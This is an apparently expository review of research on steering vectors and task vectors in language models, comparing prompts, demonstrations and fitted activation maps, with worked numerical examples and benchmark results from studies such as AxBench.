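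The vectors from instructions and demonstrations came mostly from different attention heads. The two sets of 20 heads had 7 in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, both before and after instruction tuning. This overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Among the shared heads, outputs under the two kinds of prompt became more similar in later layers.

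The true overlap may be larger than these counts. Heads selected with instructions had much lower scores, so inferring a task from an instruction seems to be spread over more heads. When many heads have similar small scores, the top 20 is a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, and two mechanisms could share heads that rank just below it.

Davidson and colleagues then built mixed vectors by selecting heads under one kind of prompt and averaging those heads' outputs under the other. Mixed vectors did worse than ordinary ones, but they generally lost less accuracy when the heads were selected under instructions and their outputs recorded during demonstrations than in the reverse combination. The heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to carry useful task information under demonstrations too, while those that matter most for demonstrations seem to contribute less under instructions.

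Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which would make sense if they carried different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well. The sum of two vectors is usually longer than either one, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention. Rescaling the combined vector to the length of a single vector could separate the two explanations.

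Instruction tuning changed the instruction vectors more than the demonstration vectors. In the OLMo-2 7B family, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised training on example responses and again after training on preferences between responses, but a final stage of reinforcement learning added little. Vectors from tuned models also improved three of the corresponding base models, although they had little or even a slightly negative effect in the Llama-3.2 models. A base model can evidently use a task representation that it does not readily form from an instruction. Because tuning changes instruction vectors, it is risky to extend Kirsanov and colleagues' results for instructions to tuned models.

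The two sets of heads overlap but differ, which is good evidence against a single shared mechanism at the level of attention heads. The contributions of different heads may still converge on a common representation later in the computation. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a common representation.

### Which token carries the task

A task vector comes from one token, and the choice of token matters a great deal. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted activations from different formatting tokens in a list of questions and answers. They used Gemma 3 base models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models.

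Copying the activation at the colon just before an answer into a run without demonstrations could make the model perform the task. Activations at the other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" or the line break, almost never had this effect in the Gemma models. Yet a simple classifier could identify the task from the activations at nearly all of these tokens. Its accuracy stayed high on a set of tasks with shared vocabulary, so differences in vocabulary could explain only some of this result. A token's activation can therefore contain enough information to identify the task without being able to make the model perform it.

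Averaging a steering vector over all tokens can therefore weaken it. If only one token in ten carries the vector that triggers the task, the other nine can dilute it with displacements that merely correlate with the task. Testing the vector at each position, as Li and colleagues did, can separate triggers from correlates in a way that a classifier alone cannot.

Li and colleagues found that more demonstrations generally produced better task vectors, up to the maximum of 32 they tested. The exceptions were two tasks that required counting colours or fruits in a list. The models improved on these tasks with more demonstrations, but the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy with 32 demonstrations. Li and colleagues suggest that tasks which require keeping track of intermediate results may not fit into a single token's activation.

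Li and colleagues found that when a prompt asked for several different subtasks in one answer, the vector from the colon mostly restored only the first. The models formed representations of later subtasks at the commas between answers, although intervening at the commas alone did not recover the full ability. They therefore recommend renewing an intervention at the boundaries between subtasks. Constant steering also acts at those boundaries, but it adds the same vector for every subtask.

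### Contexts that rearrange words

Some contexts change the relations between activations in ways that no single vector captures. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) assigned familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" to the points of a grid or ring, regardless of meaning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of words produced by moving between neighbouring points. The model had to predict a next word whose point neighboured that of the current word.

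As the context grew, the average activations of the words arranged themselves into the shape of the grid or ring. Park and colleagues measured this with the Dirichlet energy, which sums the squared distances between the activations of words that are neighbours on the graph:

energy = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖² over neighbouring words i and j

If "apple" is 3 units from its neighbour "car", and "car" is 1 unit from its neighbour "bird", the energy of these two links is 3² + 1² = 10. If both distances become 1, the energy falls to 2. In the experiments, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Energy also falls if all the activations shrink together, but standardizing them gave similar, though noisier, results.

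The order of events suggests that the model infers the structure first and then uses it. But part of the effect may come more simply from attention, which mixes earlier words into each activation. In these sequences, the words just before a given word tend to be its neighbours on the graph, so this mixing alone would bring neighbours' activations closer together. Still, Park and colleagues found in a preliminary test that changing the activations along the main axes of the map affected the predictions, so the map is probably not just a by-product.

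The model's existing knowledge limited the rearrangement. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main axes of variation in the activations still showed the calendar order, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the new order. A steering method that kept only the first two axes could therefore have preserved the calendar order and discarded the order that governed the answer.

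Constant steering shifts every day by the same vector, so it cannot turn the calendar ring into the scrambled one at a given layer, which would require different shifts for different days.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini and colleagues) used similar word grids to study token trajectories in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model. Its main measure is straightening, which is how much the average angle between successive steps falls from the first layer to a later one. In the middle layers, five-token test walks were about 0.75 standard deviations straighter after a long context than after a short one. Natural text was also straighter than the same text with its tokens shuffled.

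Across five context lengths, average straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid neighbours. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation is based on only five pairs of averages and both quantities grow with context. Almost any other quantity that increased steadily would also correlate strongly.

Demonstrations did not follow this pattern. In a list of countries and capitals, activations over the formatting before each answer became straighter with every example, but activations over the answers showed no significant trend (p = 0.72), even though Hosseini and colleagues analysed only sequences that the model answered correctly. In a set of riddles, activations over the answers became less straight after eight examples. Straightening seems to occur when a model continues a predictable sequence, and a model can carry out a demonstrated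 task without it. Hosseini and colleagues did not manipulate straightness, so their results do not show that straighter activations cause better predictions, even in the grids.

### Relevant prompts and better activations

In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested whether a relevant instruction organizes a text's activations better than an irrelevant one, using 20 task prompts and five strings of random words. They trained classifiers on the resulting activations, mostly averaged over tokens, to detect toxic comments, sentiment, topics and logical inference.

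Relevant prompts had no consistent advantage. With BERT, almost any prompt, including random words, improved the classification of toxic comments and film reviews. With GPT-2, prompts worsened classification on both tasks. On other tasks, a relevant prompt sometimes did no better than one written for a different task.

A serious limitation is that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are small, date from 2018 and 2019, and have no instruction tuning. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy warn that the results may not hold for larger, instruction-tuned models. Still, the findings fit those of Kirsanov and colleagues, who saw little reorganization at a sentence's own tokens after an instruction. The changes they did see at those tokens came from demonstrations, which Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy did not test.

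In one control experiment that bears directly on steering, they computed separate vectors for the prompt and the text, then averaged the two. With a fixed prompt, this rescales every text vector equally and shifts it by the same amount. The classifier's score for one BERT layer stayed between 60.47 and 60.49, whichever prompt they used. This is expected, since a trained classifier can adjust its threshold to compensate for a constant shift.

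A language model's readout does not adjust in this way. In the joy and anger example, adding a constant vector corrected every wrong answer while leaving the classes exactly as separable as before. A steering vector can therefore change behaviour without improving how the activations are organized, and a prompt that does improve their organization may still not improve the answers.

### Choosing prompts for extracting steering vectors

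A difference-in-means vector reflects the mechanism that its source prompts activate. Davidson and colleagues found that two vectors for the same task, one from instructions and one from demonstrations, can draw on mostly different attention heads. If a vector extracted from demonstrations fails to reproduce the effect of an instruction, it may be because the vector captures a different mechanism, and another vector might still reproduce the effect.

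Steering vectors made from different prompts can point in very different directions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven moved behaviour in the intended direction on average and none was clearly best, but their directions often differed. The effect also varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors trained on the same data with different prompts, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

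That study interprets the vectors as different linear approximations to one nonlinear representation of the behaviour, but separate mechanisms that lead to the same output would produce much the same data. Cosine similarity between the vectors cannot distinguish these explanations, because later layers may turn different vectors into similar changes. A more informative test would apply each vector at equal strength and compare the resulting activations in later layers.

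A steering vector depends on the examples used to extract it as well as on the type of prompt. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports that context moves each concept differently in six model families, in a pattern that the models partly share. A vector averaged over one set of concepts may therefore fit another set poorly, even with the same prompt wording. A reasonable precaution is to extract vectors from instructions and from demonstrations, both at the token just before the answer and across the text, and to compare their effects on new inputs at equal strength.

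## Fitted transformations from one prompt's activations to another's

Constant steering moves every activation at a layer by the same amount, while some prompts also change the distances between different inputs' activations. In the preprint *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) measured how much of a prompt's effect each kind of change accounts for. They ran the same short texts or images through a model under prompt A and again under prompt B. They then fitted a single map from A's activations to B's and tested it on stimuli left out of the fit. Earlier studies mostly summarized a prompt's effect in a number such as capacity or curvature, whereas a fitted map can be put back into the model to see what it does.

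This comparison uses two prompts and no unprompted run, so prompt A serves as the baseline. For any stimulus, the change from A to B equals B's displacement minus A's, because the unprompted activation cancels.

### Five classes of map

Let x be a stimulus's activation under prompt A, written as a row of numbers. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit five classes of map, from the most rigid to the most flexible:

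- A shift, x + b, adds the same vector b to every activation.
- A rotation or reflection with uniform scaling, b + c(x − a)Q, also turns or mirrors the whole cloud of activations with a matrix Q and stretches it by one factor c.
- Axis-wise scaling, b + (x − a)QD, gives each coordinate its own stretching factor after the rotation. The factors are the diagonal entries of D.
- An affine map, b + (x − a)M, allows any matrix M, so each new coordinate can be any weighted mix of the old ones.
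- A nonlinear map, b + g(x − a), replaces the matrix with a small neural network g.

In every transformation except the shift, a is the average activation under A and b is the average under B. In the shift, the best b is the difference in means, which is the average under B minus the average under A. The shift is therefore constant steering at strength 1 with the vector that best matches the activations.

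To score a map, let RSS_0 be the summed squared distance between each stimulus's two activations, and RSS_k the sum that remains after map k has been applied to A's activations. Both sums use only held-out stimuli. The share of the squared change that the map explains is

R²_k = (RSS_0 − RSS_k) / RSS_0

and the incremental share, the credit due to the extra flexibility of class k, is

ΔR²_k = R²_k − R²_(k−1)

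The five increments and the unexplained remainder add up to 1. An increment can be negative if a more flexible map does worse on new stimuli.

### A shift that explains most of the change

Suppose four stories vary in topic and emotion. The topic t is +1 for career and −1 for travel, and the emotion e is +1 for joy and −1 for sadness. Prompt A is a question about the topic, and it gives each story the activation (2t, 0.5e). Prompt B is a question about the emotion, and it gives each story the activation (0.5t + 5, 2e). Two stories that differ only in topic are 4 apart under A and 1 apart under B, while two that differ only in emotion are 1 apart under A and 4 apart under B.

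A story's activation changes by (5 − 1.5t, 1.5e), and the squared length of this change averages 25 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 29.5. The best shift, (5, 0), accounts for 25 of that, or 85 percent, and doesn't change any distance between stories.

| Best map in the class | Squared change explained | Distance, topic differs | Distance, emotion differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 85% | 4 | 1 |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | 89% | 1.9 | 0.5 |
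| Axis-wise scaling | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| Affine | 100% | 1 | 4 |

Rotation does not improve the fit here, and the best uniform scaling factor is 0.47. Scaling by this factor improves the fit because the topic coordinate was much too wide, but it also shrinks the emotion coordinate, which was already too narrow. Topic differences remain four times as large as emotion differences. Only a map that shrinks the topic coordinate to a quarter of its original width and stretches the emotion coordinate fourfold reproduces the effect of prompt B.

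The shift's share depends heavily on the offset, which is 5 here. With an offset of 50, the best shift would explain 99.8 percent of the squared change, and with no offset it would explain none, but the prompt would rearrange the stories the same way in both cases. We can therefore infer little from a large share about how much a prompt reorganizes its inputs.

The split between axis-wise and affine maps has a similar weakness. If we rotate the whole example by 45 degrees, each coordinate mixes topic and emotion equally. The best axis-wise map then does no better than uniform scaling, because neither coordinate needs more stretching than the other, and the remaining 11 percent goes to the affine map. Yet the prompt still only weakens topic and strengthens emotion. Improvements that a study attributes to affine maps may come from this kind of simple rescaling, along directions that don't line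 up with the model's coordinates.

### Models, stimuli and prompt pairs

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three vision-language models (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). They used three datasets for each type of model, each with 1,000 to 1,920 stimuli. Most of the datasets cross two attributes, as the example does. The emotional stories, for instance, combine eight emotions with eight topics, with thirty stories for each combination. The other text datasets cover writing style and numbers, and the image datasets cover emotion, artistic style and the number of people in a photograph.

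The prompts are open questions ("What emotion does this text express?"), yes/no questions about one value ("Does this text express joy?") or irrelevant questions ("What is the capital of France?"). Cheng and Kriegeskorte paired them in six ways:

- an open question about one attribute, then an open question about the other;
- a yes/no question about one attribute, then a yes/no question about the other;
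- an open question, then a yes/no question about the same attribute;
- two yes/no questions about the same attribute;
- an irrelevant question, then an open question;
- an irrelevant question, then a yes/no question.

At every layer, they recorded the activation of the last input token, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. For five-fold cross-validation, they split the stimuli into five parts, fitted each map on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

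The affine maps need to be tested on held-out stimuli. Llama's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so M has nearly 17 million entries, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit it on about 1,500 stories. They use ridge regression, which penalizes large entries, but the map could still fit its training stories very closely without predicting new ones.

The nonlinear class has the opposite problem. Its network passes everything through a hidden layer of 512 units, so its outputs can vary in at most 512 directions. An affine map's outputs can vary in thousands, so in practice the nonlinear class does not contain every affine map. Cheng and Kriegeskorte say its score is only a lower bound on what nonlinear maps could explain.

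### Growth with depth and the share of each class

The change from one prompt to another grew almost steadily from the first layer to the last. Cheng and Kriegeskorte divide the squared change by the squared size of A's activations. This ratio was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in the early layers and between 0.1 and 1 in the top layers. Its square root shows that the change grew from 1 to 10 percent of the activation's size to between about a third and all of it. Some growth is expected in the language models because the last token is the same piece of formatting under both prompts, so it starts from the same embedding and can only differ by what the layers add.

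Replacing an irrelevant question with a relevant one caused the largest changes. Swapping two yes/no questions about the same attribute caused the smallest.

The total change can grow steadily even if only some layers reorganize their inputs. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared activations with and without a system prompt in 17 instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used centered kernel alignment, which compares the geometry among the tokens of a single query and ignores any shift, rotation or uniform scaling that applies to all the tokens alike. The share of layers in which the prompts noticeably altered this geometry ranged from 4 percent in a small Qwen model to 69 percent in OLMo-2-7B, and the affected layers formed continuous bands.

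Safety instructions altered the geometry in only 7 percent of layers on average. Usama and Chang take this as a sign that the models do not act on these instructions deeply. Their measure alone cannot support that conclusion, because a safety prompt that shifted every token's activations equally would leave the score unchanged even if it strongly affected the answer.

In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's decomposition, shifts explained the largest share of the change, dominating the early layers and remaining substantial throughout. Affine mixing added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis-wise scaling and nonlinearity added small, roughly equal shares. The order was the same in all six groups of prompt pairs. The more flexible maps contributed mainly in the middle and late layers.

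Transformations between two yes/no questions relied more on rotation and affine mixing than those between other pairs of prompts. This makes sense if the last token's activation mostly encodes the coming "yes" or "no". If a set has as many joyful stories as sad ones, changing the question from joy to sadness barely moves the average activation, even though the activations for joyful and sad stories swap positions. But unlike Llama and Qwen, OPT relied more on shifts for yes/no questions about the same attribute.

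OPT also depended less on shifts in its early layers than the other two language models, Llama and Qwen. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that Llama and Qwen may use a compact "instruction code", while OPT spreads the effect of a prompt over many directions. But OPT is also a smaller, older base model, and it received its questions in a plain question-and-answer layout rather than a chat format. Any of these differences could be responsible. Among the vision-language models, BLIP-2 relied most on shifts in late layers, possibly because its image-processing module passes on something like a steering vector. Neither explanation has been tested.

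Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, used a different method and found both a shift and a rescaling. They gave two models a question followed by an image of coloured shapes, and examined the activations of the image tokens. The activations for objects the question referred to shared an extra vector. Adding this vector to an object the question did not refer to, or removing it from one it did, changed the answer in about 60 percent of counting questions and nearly always in two simpler tasks.

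Song and colleagues also found that a prompt to focus on shape strengthened the representation of each object's own shape. They computed a vector for every shape (the average activation of objects with that shape minus the average of all objects) and projected each object's activation onto the vector for its shape. The prompt raised these projections on average and hardly changed the corresponding projections for colour. Adding one vector to all the activations could not raise the projections for every shape, because the shape vectors average out to zero, so a vector that raises the projection for some shapes must lower it for another. Raising them all takes a change in gain, like the stretching of the emotion coordinate in the example.

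### Representational dissimilarity matrices

Cheng and Kriegeskorte compare geometries directly using representational dissimilarity matrices, a method from neuroscience. Each matrix has a row and a column for each stimulus, and each entry is the distance between two stimuli's activations. They compare this matrix with a target matrix built from the labels that prompt B asks for. If B asks how many people are in a photograph, the target distance between two photographs is the difference between their counts. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two matrices, which depends only on how the distances rank.

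Four stories form six pairs. The target distance is 0 for two stories with the same emotion and 1 for two with different emotions. The correlation between measured and target distances is 0 under prompt A and 0.87 under prompt B. The best shift explains 85 percent of the squared change but leaves the correlation at 0. Uniform scaling and rotation also leave it at 0, because they keep the distances in the same order. Axis-wise scaling raises it to 0.87.

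In the six models, activations matched their prompt's target more closely in deeper layers. In the top layers, B's activations fitted B's target clearly better than A's activations did. The silhouette score, computed with B's labels, showed the same pattern. Prompting therefore reorganizes the last token's activations around the question asked. A shift explains more of the change in activations than anything else, but it contributes nothing to this reorganization.

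### Replacing one activation

To test how the fitted maps affect behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran the model on new stimuli under prompt A, replaced the last input token's activation at a single layer with its mapped version, and let the model answer. They used keywords to score whether each answer was relevant, meaning it addressed what prompt B asked about, and whether it was accurate, meaning it gave the right label for that stimulus.

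As a reference, they inserted the stimulus's real activation under prompt B at the same place. This is a ceiling for the fitted maps, which are all fitted to reproduce that activation, so a perfect map would give the same output. Inserting the activation differs from using prompt B because, in the remaining layers, the last token and every token of the answer still attend to earlier tokens that the model processed under prompt A. A map that reaches the ceiling has therefore reproduced everything that one activation can transmit, which may be less than the prompt's whole effect. The ceiling applies only to matching the activation, and a faulty map could still exceed the reference's accuracy by luck.

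Shifts alone moved behaviour substantially towards prompt B's, and each more flexible class of map came closer to the ceiling. Shifts and uniformly scaled rotations could not improve the match to B's geometry, axis-wise scaling improved it somewhat, and affine maps were the first to come close. Nonlinear maps matched the geometry best, but they improved on affine maps by less than affine maps improved on axis-wise scaling. The geometry scores describe the mapped activations, and only the behavioural scores test what the rest of the model does with them.

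In some published examples, a shift changed the type of answer but didn't make the answer depend on the image. Prompt A asked LLaVA-OneVision for the capital of France, and prompt B asked how many people were in the image. Without intervention, the model answered "Paris" for all seven images. After the shift, it repeatedly answered "two". Affine maps gave the same count as the inserted B activation for five of the seven images.

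The shift's effect depended on the source prompt. When prompt A was about whether the image contained people, the shift turned "yes" into varied counts such as "five", "four" and "one", most of which agreed with the ceiling. The activation probably already held more information about the people in the picture. But for the two images without people, the answer stayed "no", while the B activation produced a zero. The shift worked less well on Qwen3-VL. In all five published examples, its answer still only confirmed that there were people after the shift, but gave the number after the affine map. There are too few examples to estimate how common the effect is.

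Rotation with uniform scaling also produced five matching counts out of seven in the Paris case. As in the joy and anger example, behaviour improved although the ranking of distances between stimuli stayed the same. This may be because the rotation aligned differences between images with directions that the later layers respond to.

This makes it hard to say why affine maps improve behaviour. They restore B's geometry, but they also bring each activation closer to its real value under B, and the improvement could come from that alone. A cleaner test would compare maps that leave equally large errors but differ in how well they reproduce the geometry.

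### New wordings and new stimuli

To test whether the maps depend on a question's exact phrasing, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps to three paraphrases of prompt B and tested them against the activations for the original wording. They tried only two combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on the emotional stories, these maps did almost as well as maps fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision on artistic styles, they came close to maps fitted to the original only in deeper layers.

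Maps transferred less evenly between datasets. In Llama's deeper layers, the shift fitted on the emotional stories explained much less of the change when applied to the writing-style passages. Transfer from the writing-style passages to the emotional stories worked better.

In the four-story example, the best shift would be (3.5, 0) if a researcher used only career stories (t = +1) and (6.5, 0) if they used only travel stories. Each shift fits its own dataset but is badly off for the other. The map that rescales the two axes works for both because it captures how the prompt changes each story's activations, not just the average change in one sample. A steering vector can therefore fail on new inputs even when the prompt acts on them by the same rule.

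### Consequences for methods that only add a vector

The difference in means is the best shift, so no other single vector would explain more of the change in activations at that layer, for those stimuli. The affine map does better because it moves each activation by an amount that depends on where it starts. In the example, the joyful career story moves by (3.5, 1.5) and the sad travel story by (6.5, −1.5).

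*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It treats steering as optimal transport, which turns one cloud of activations into another with the least total squared movement. If both clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) and have the same spread and orientation, the best map is a pure shift by the difference in means. If the spread or orientation differs, the best map is affine. In the example, the variance of topic falls from 4 to 0.25 and the variance of emotion rises from 0.25 to 4, so a shift is not enough. The transport formula scales topic by a quarter and emotion by four, the same factors as before.

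Transport methods match whole clouds of activations, whereas Cheng and Kriegeskorte match individual stimuli. Suppose prompt B had also swapped the positions of joyful and sad stories. The cloud would look the same, so a transport map would send every joyful story to where prompt B puts a sad one. A paired fit would detect the reflection. When the change comes from a prompt, it makes sense to use pairs because they are easy to obtain by running the same text under both prompts.

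Some steering methods already do more than shift activations. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) describes two versions of Activation Transport, which treats each coordinate of the activation separately. Mean-AcT only shifts the coordinates, and Linear-AcT also rescales them. Linear-AcT would solve the original example exactly. In the version turned by 45 degrees, it would do no better than a shift, because each coordinate takes the same set of values under both prompts, apart from the offset, and the remaining difference is in how the coordinates vary together. If Cheng and Kriegeskorte's affine gains are typical, methods that treat coordinates one at a time will miss much of the reorganization. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) is more flexible. It varies the steering direction with the current activation and includes adding a fixed vector as a special case.

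These results leave open whether adding a vector is enough to control behaviour. Cheng and Kriegeskorte applied each shift at its fitted strength, at one layer and one token. Users of steering vectors usually tune the strength and often steer many tokens, and a shift larger than the average change might alter the answer more reliably. They could also vary the strength from token to token. The evidence comes only from short instructions with brief answers, in models of at most about 8 billion parameters, and does not cover demonstrations, trained soft prompts or long contexts.

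The maps fit well on average across stimuli but can still fail on individual ones. In the Paris case, inserting the real B activation for one photograph produced "10", while the shift, the rotation and the affine map all produced "two". Adding a vector may be enough for a behaviour that is the same whatever the input, such as answering with a number. When the right answer depends on the input, as a count does, Cheng and Kriegeskorte's results support using a map that can also rescale and mix directions.

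## Steering methods trained to copy a prompt token by token

Cheng and Kriegeskorte's maps act only on the last token before the answer, but a prompt keeps affecting every token the model writes after that. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the displacement the prompt causes at each of these tokens and trained steering methods to reproduce it. They call such a method a Prompt Steering Replacement.

### Accumulated and local displacement

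The usual displacement accumulates over all layers up to the one measured. The local displacement is only what one layer adds by reading directly from the prompt. It equals the layer's prompted output minus its output when the activations at the prompt's own tokens are replaced with those from an unprompted run.

Suppose a token enters a layer as (3, 1) with the prompt and as (2, 1) without it. The layer adds (0, 3) with the prompt, giving (3, 4), and (0, 1) without it, giving (2, 2). If the token keeps its prompted activation but the layer cannot read the prompt, the layer adds (0, 2), giving (3, 3). The accumulated displacement is the first output minus the second, or (1, 2). The local displacement is the first minus the third, or (0, 1). The remaining (1, 1) consists of (1, 0) that the token brought from earlier layers and (0, 1) that the layer added in response to activations that had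 already changed. Local displacements therefore need not add up to the accumulated one.

In two Llama models and one Qwen model, layers that took almost nothing from the prompt, except at the first few tokens of the question, alternated with more active ones. The accumulated displacement began to level off around the last layer with a large local contribution. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, that layer or the next was the one used for single-layer steering. For two of the models, the steering layer had been chosen from earlier trials of what worked best. Measuring local displacement might therefore show where to steer without testing every layer.

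### One direction and equal strength

Constant steering could match a prompt exactly only if all displacements at a layer had the same direction and length, but their lengths differ. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the displacement at layer 16 was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Other traits and models behaved similarly. The strongest displacements fell at sentence boundaries and at what they call branching points, where the response could turn towards or away from flattery. They illustrate this pattern with two responses, so it is plausible but not yet tested as a general rule.

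They base the assumption of a single direction on earlier evidence that one direction can represent a trait. They test it indirectly, through how well a method with one direction can imitate the prompt.

### Prompt Steering Replacement

The copy keeps the single direction but gives each token its own strength, which it computes from the token's unsteered activation h:

h → h + α λ(h) z

λ(h) = ReLU(w · h + b)

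ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the direction z, the weights w and the offset b, and the user sets the overall strength α. Computing each token's steering strength from its activation h makes sense because the prompt's share of that token's attention also depends on h.

In the earlier example, two tokens had displacements of (−0.25, 1) and (−0.75, 3), and constant steering could not match both with a single strength. Let z = (−0.5, 2), w = (1, 0), b = −1 and α = 1. If the tokens' activations are (1.5, 2) and (2.5, 2), their strengths are 0.5 and 1.5, and the copy reproduces both displacements exactly. A third token at (0.5, 2) has a strength of zero, so the copy does not change its activation.

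A single-layer copy makes this change once. An all-layer copy makes it in every layer, with a separate direction and strength function for each, so later changes act on activations that earlier ones have already altered.

To build the training data for personality traits, the model generates responses with the prompt in place, and judge models score each one for the trait and for coherence. Training uses only responses that pass on both. Because the steering method learns only from cases where the prompt worked, it could do better than the prompt does on average.

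Heyman and Vandeputte compared two training objectives. Activation matching minimizes the squared distance between the copy's activations and the prompted ones. It sums this error over the steered layer and all later layers for a single-layer copy, and over the whole network for an all-layer copy. Output matching maximizes the probability of the prompted response and does not constrain the activations.

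Neither activation matching nor output matching is always better. For the single-layer copy in Llama-3.1-8B, activation matching gave a trait score of 74.7 and output matching gave 45.0. For the single-layer copy on format instructions in Gemma-2-9B, output matching did better, with 66.1 percent of responses correct compared with 47.5 percent for activation matching. If one direction cannot reproduce the prompt's activations, output matching can still learn another way to produce the right text.

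### Trait scores at equal coherence

Stronger steering usually makes a model express a trait more fully but write less coherently. To compare methods fairly, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted α until each steered model's text was as coherent as the prompted model's. They then averaged the trait scores for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Every trained method in this table uses activation matching.

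| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Copy, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Copy, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

In Qwen, the all-layer copy beats the prompt by 12 points and difference in means by 49. Of those 49 points, training the constant vector accounts for 14, and giving it a separate version in every layer accounts for another 35. Letting the strength vary by token adds only 0.3 points when all layers are steered, compared with 12 when a single layer is steered.

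Heyman and Vandeputte also report that, at a fixed coherence of 80, the single-layer copy scores 98.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 95.7 for prompting. The copy's score falls to 74.7 when it has to be as coherent as the prompted model.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether steering could make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. A judge model gives each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), for relevance to the request (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

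score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

It also runs from 0 to 2. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33, so fluent text full of the concept scores 0 if it ignores the request.

For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. For each steering method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, using half of the requests to choose the best one for each concept and the other half to test it. Prompting had no strength to tune, yet it scored 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.178 for difference in means at layer 20 and 0.297 at layer 10.

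Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer copy scored 0.871 on the same 500 concepts. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting. The scores improved because the model expressed the concept more often. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the concept score rose from 0.72 to 1.06, while relevance fell from 1.76 to 1.43.

Part of the copy's lead may also come from its training data. On AxBench, a stronger model wrote the responses used to train the copy, while the prompted Gemma wrote its own responses. The copy may have learned some of the stronger model's skill at fitting a concept into an answer.

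Other steering methods have since had mixed results against prompting on AxBench. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained a network that reads a description of the concept and moves each activation at one layer in three small steps, recomputing the direction each time. On Gemma-2-2B, it scored 1.015 on concepts absent from its training data, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On Gemma-2-9B, its lead was only 0.022. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found that prompting was still the strongest method on AxBench, but its own method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. Whether steering beats prompting evidently depends on the task, the model and how much training the steering method receives.

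The assumption of a single direction does not hold for the network that Jin and colleagues trained. Its changes to different tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.29, whereas changes along one direction would have a similarity of 1. They trained it to produce good answers, not to copy a prompt, so the result shows that changing tokens in different directions can work well, but it does not show that prompts do this.

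### Format instructions and the limits of one direction

The copies did worse at reproducing format instructions, such as writing in capitals or answering in JSON. A script checks whether each response complies. These are the percentages of Gemma-2-9B's responses that complied, with each method used alone and together with the prompt.

| Method | Alone | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.4 | 85.7 |
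| Constant vector, one layer, output matching | 13.4 | 91.5 |
| Copy, one layer, output matching | 66.1 | 93.1 |
| Constant vectors, all layers, activation matching | 19.0 | 93.6 |
| Copy, all layers, activation matching | 71.3 | 92.4 |
| Copy, all layers, output matching | 71.9 | 87.6 |

The highest-scoring copy reaches 71.9 percent, well below the prompt's 85.7, and lowers coherence to 82. The activation-matched copy is better for practical use because it scores only 0.6 points lower and keeps coherence at 95.

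Part of the gap comes from the test's design. Five of the twelve instruction types need an additional detail, such as the number of sections to write. The copy learns only one direction per layer for each type, so it can't distinguish a request for two sections from a request for three. Excluding these five types halves the gap, with prompting scoring 85.4 and the best copy 78.7.

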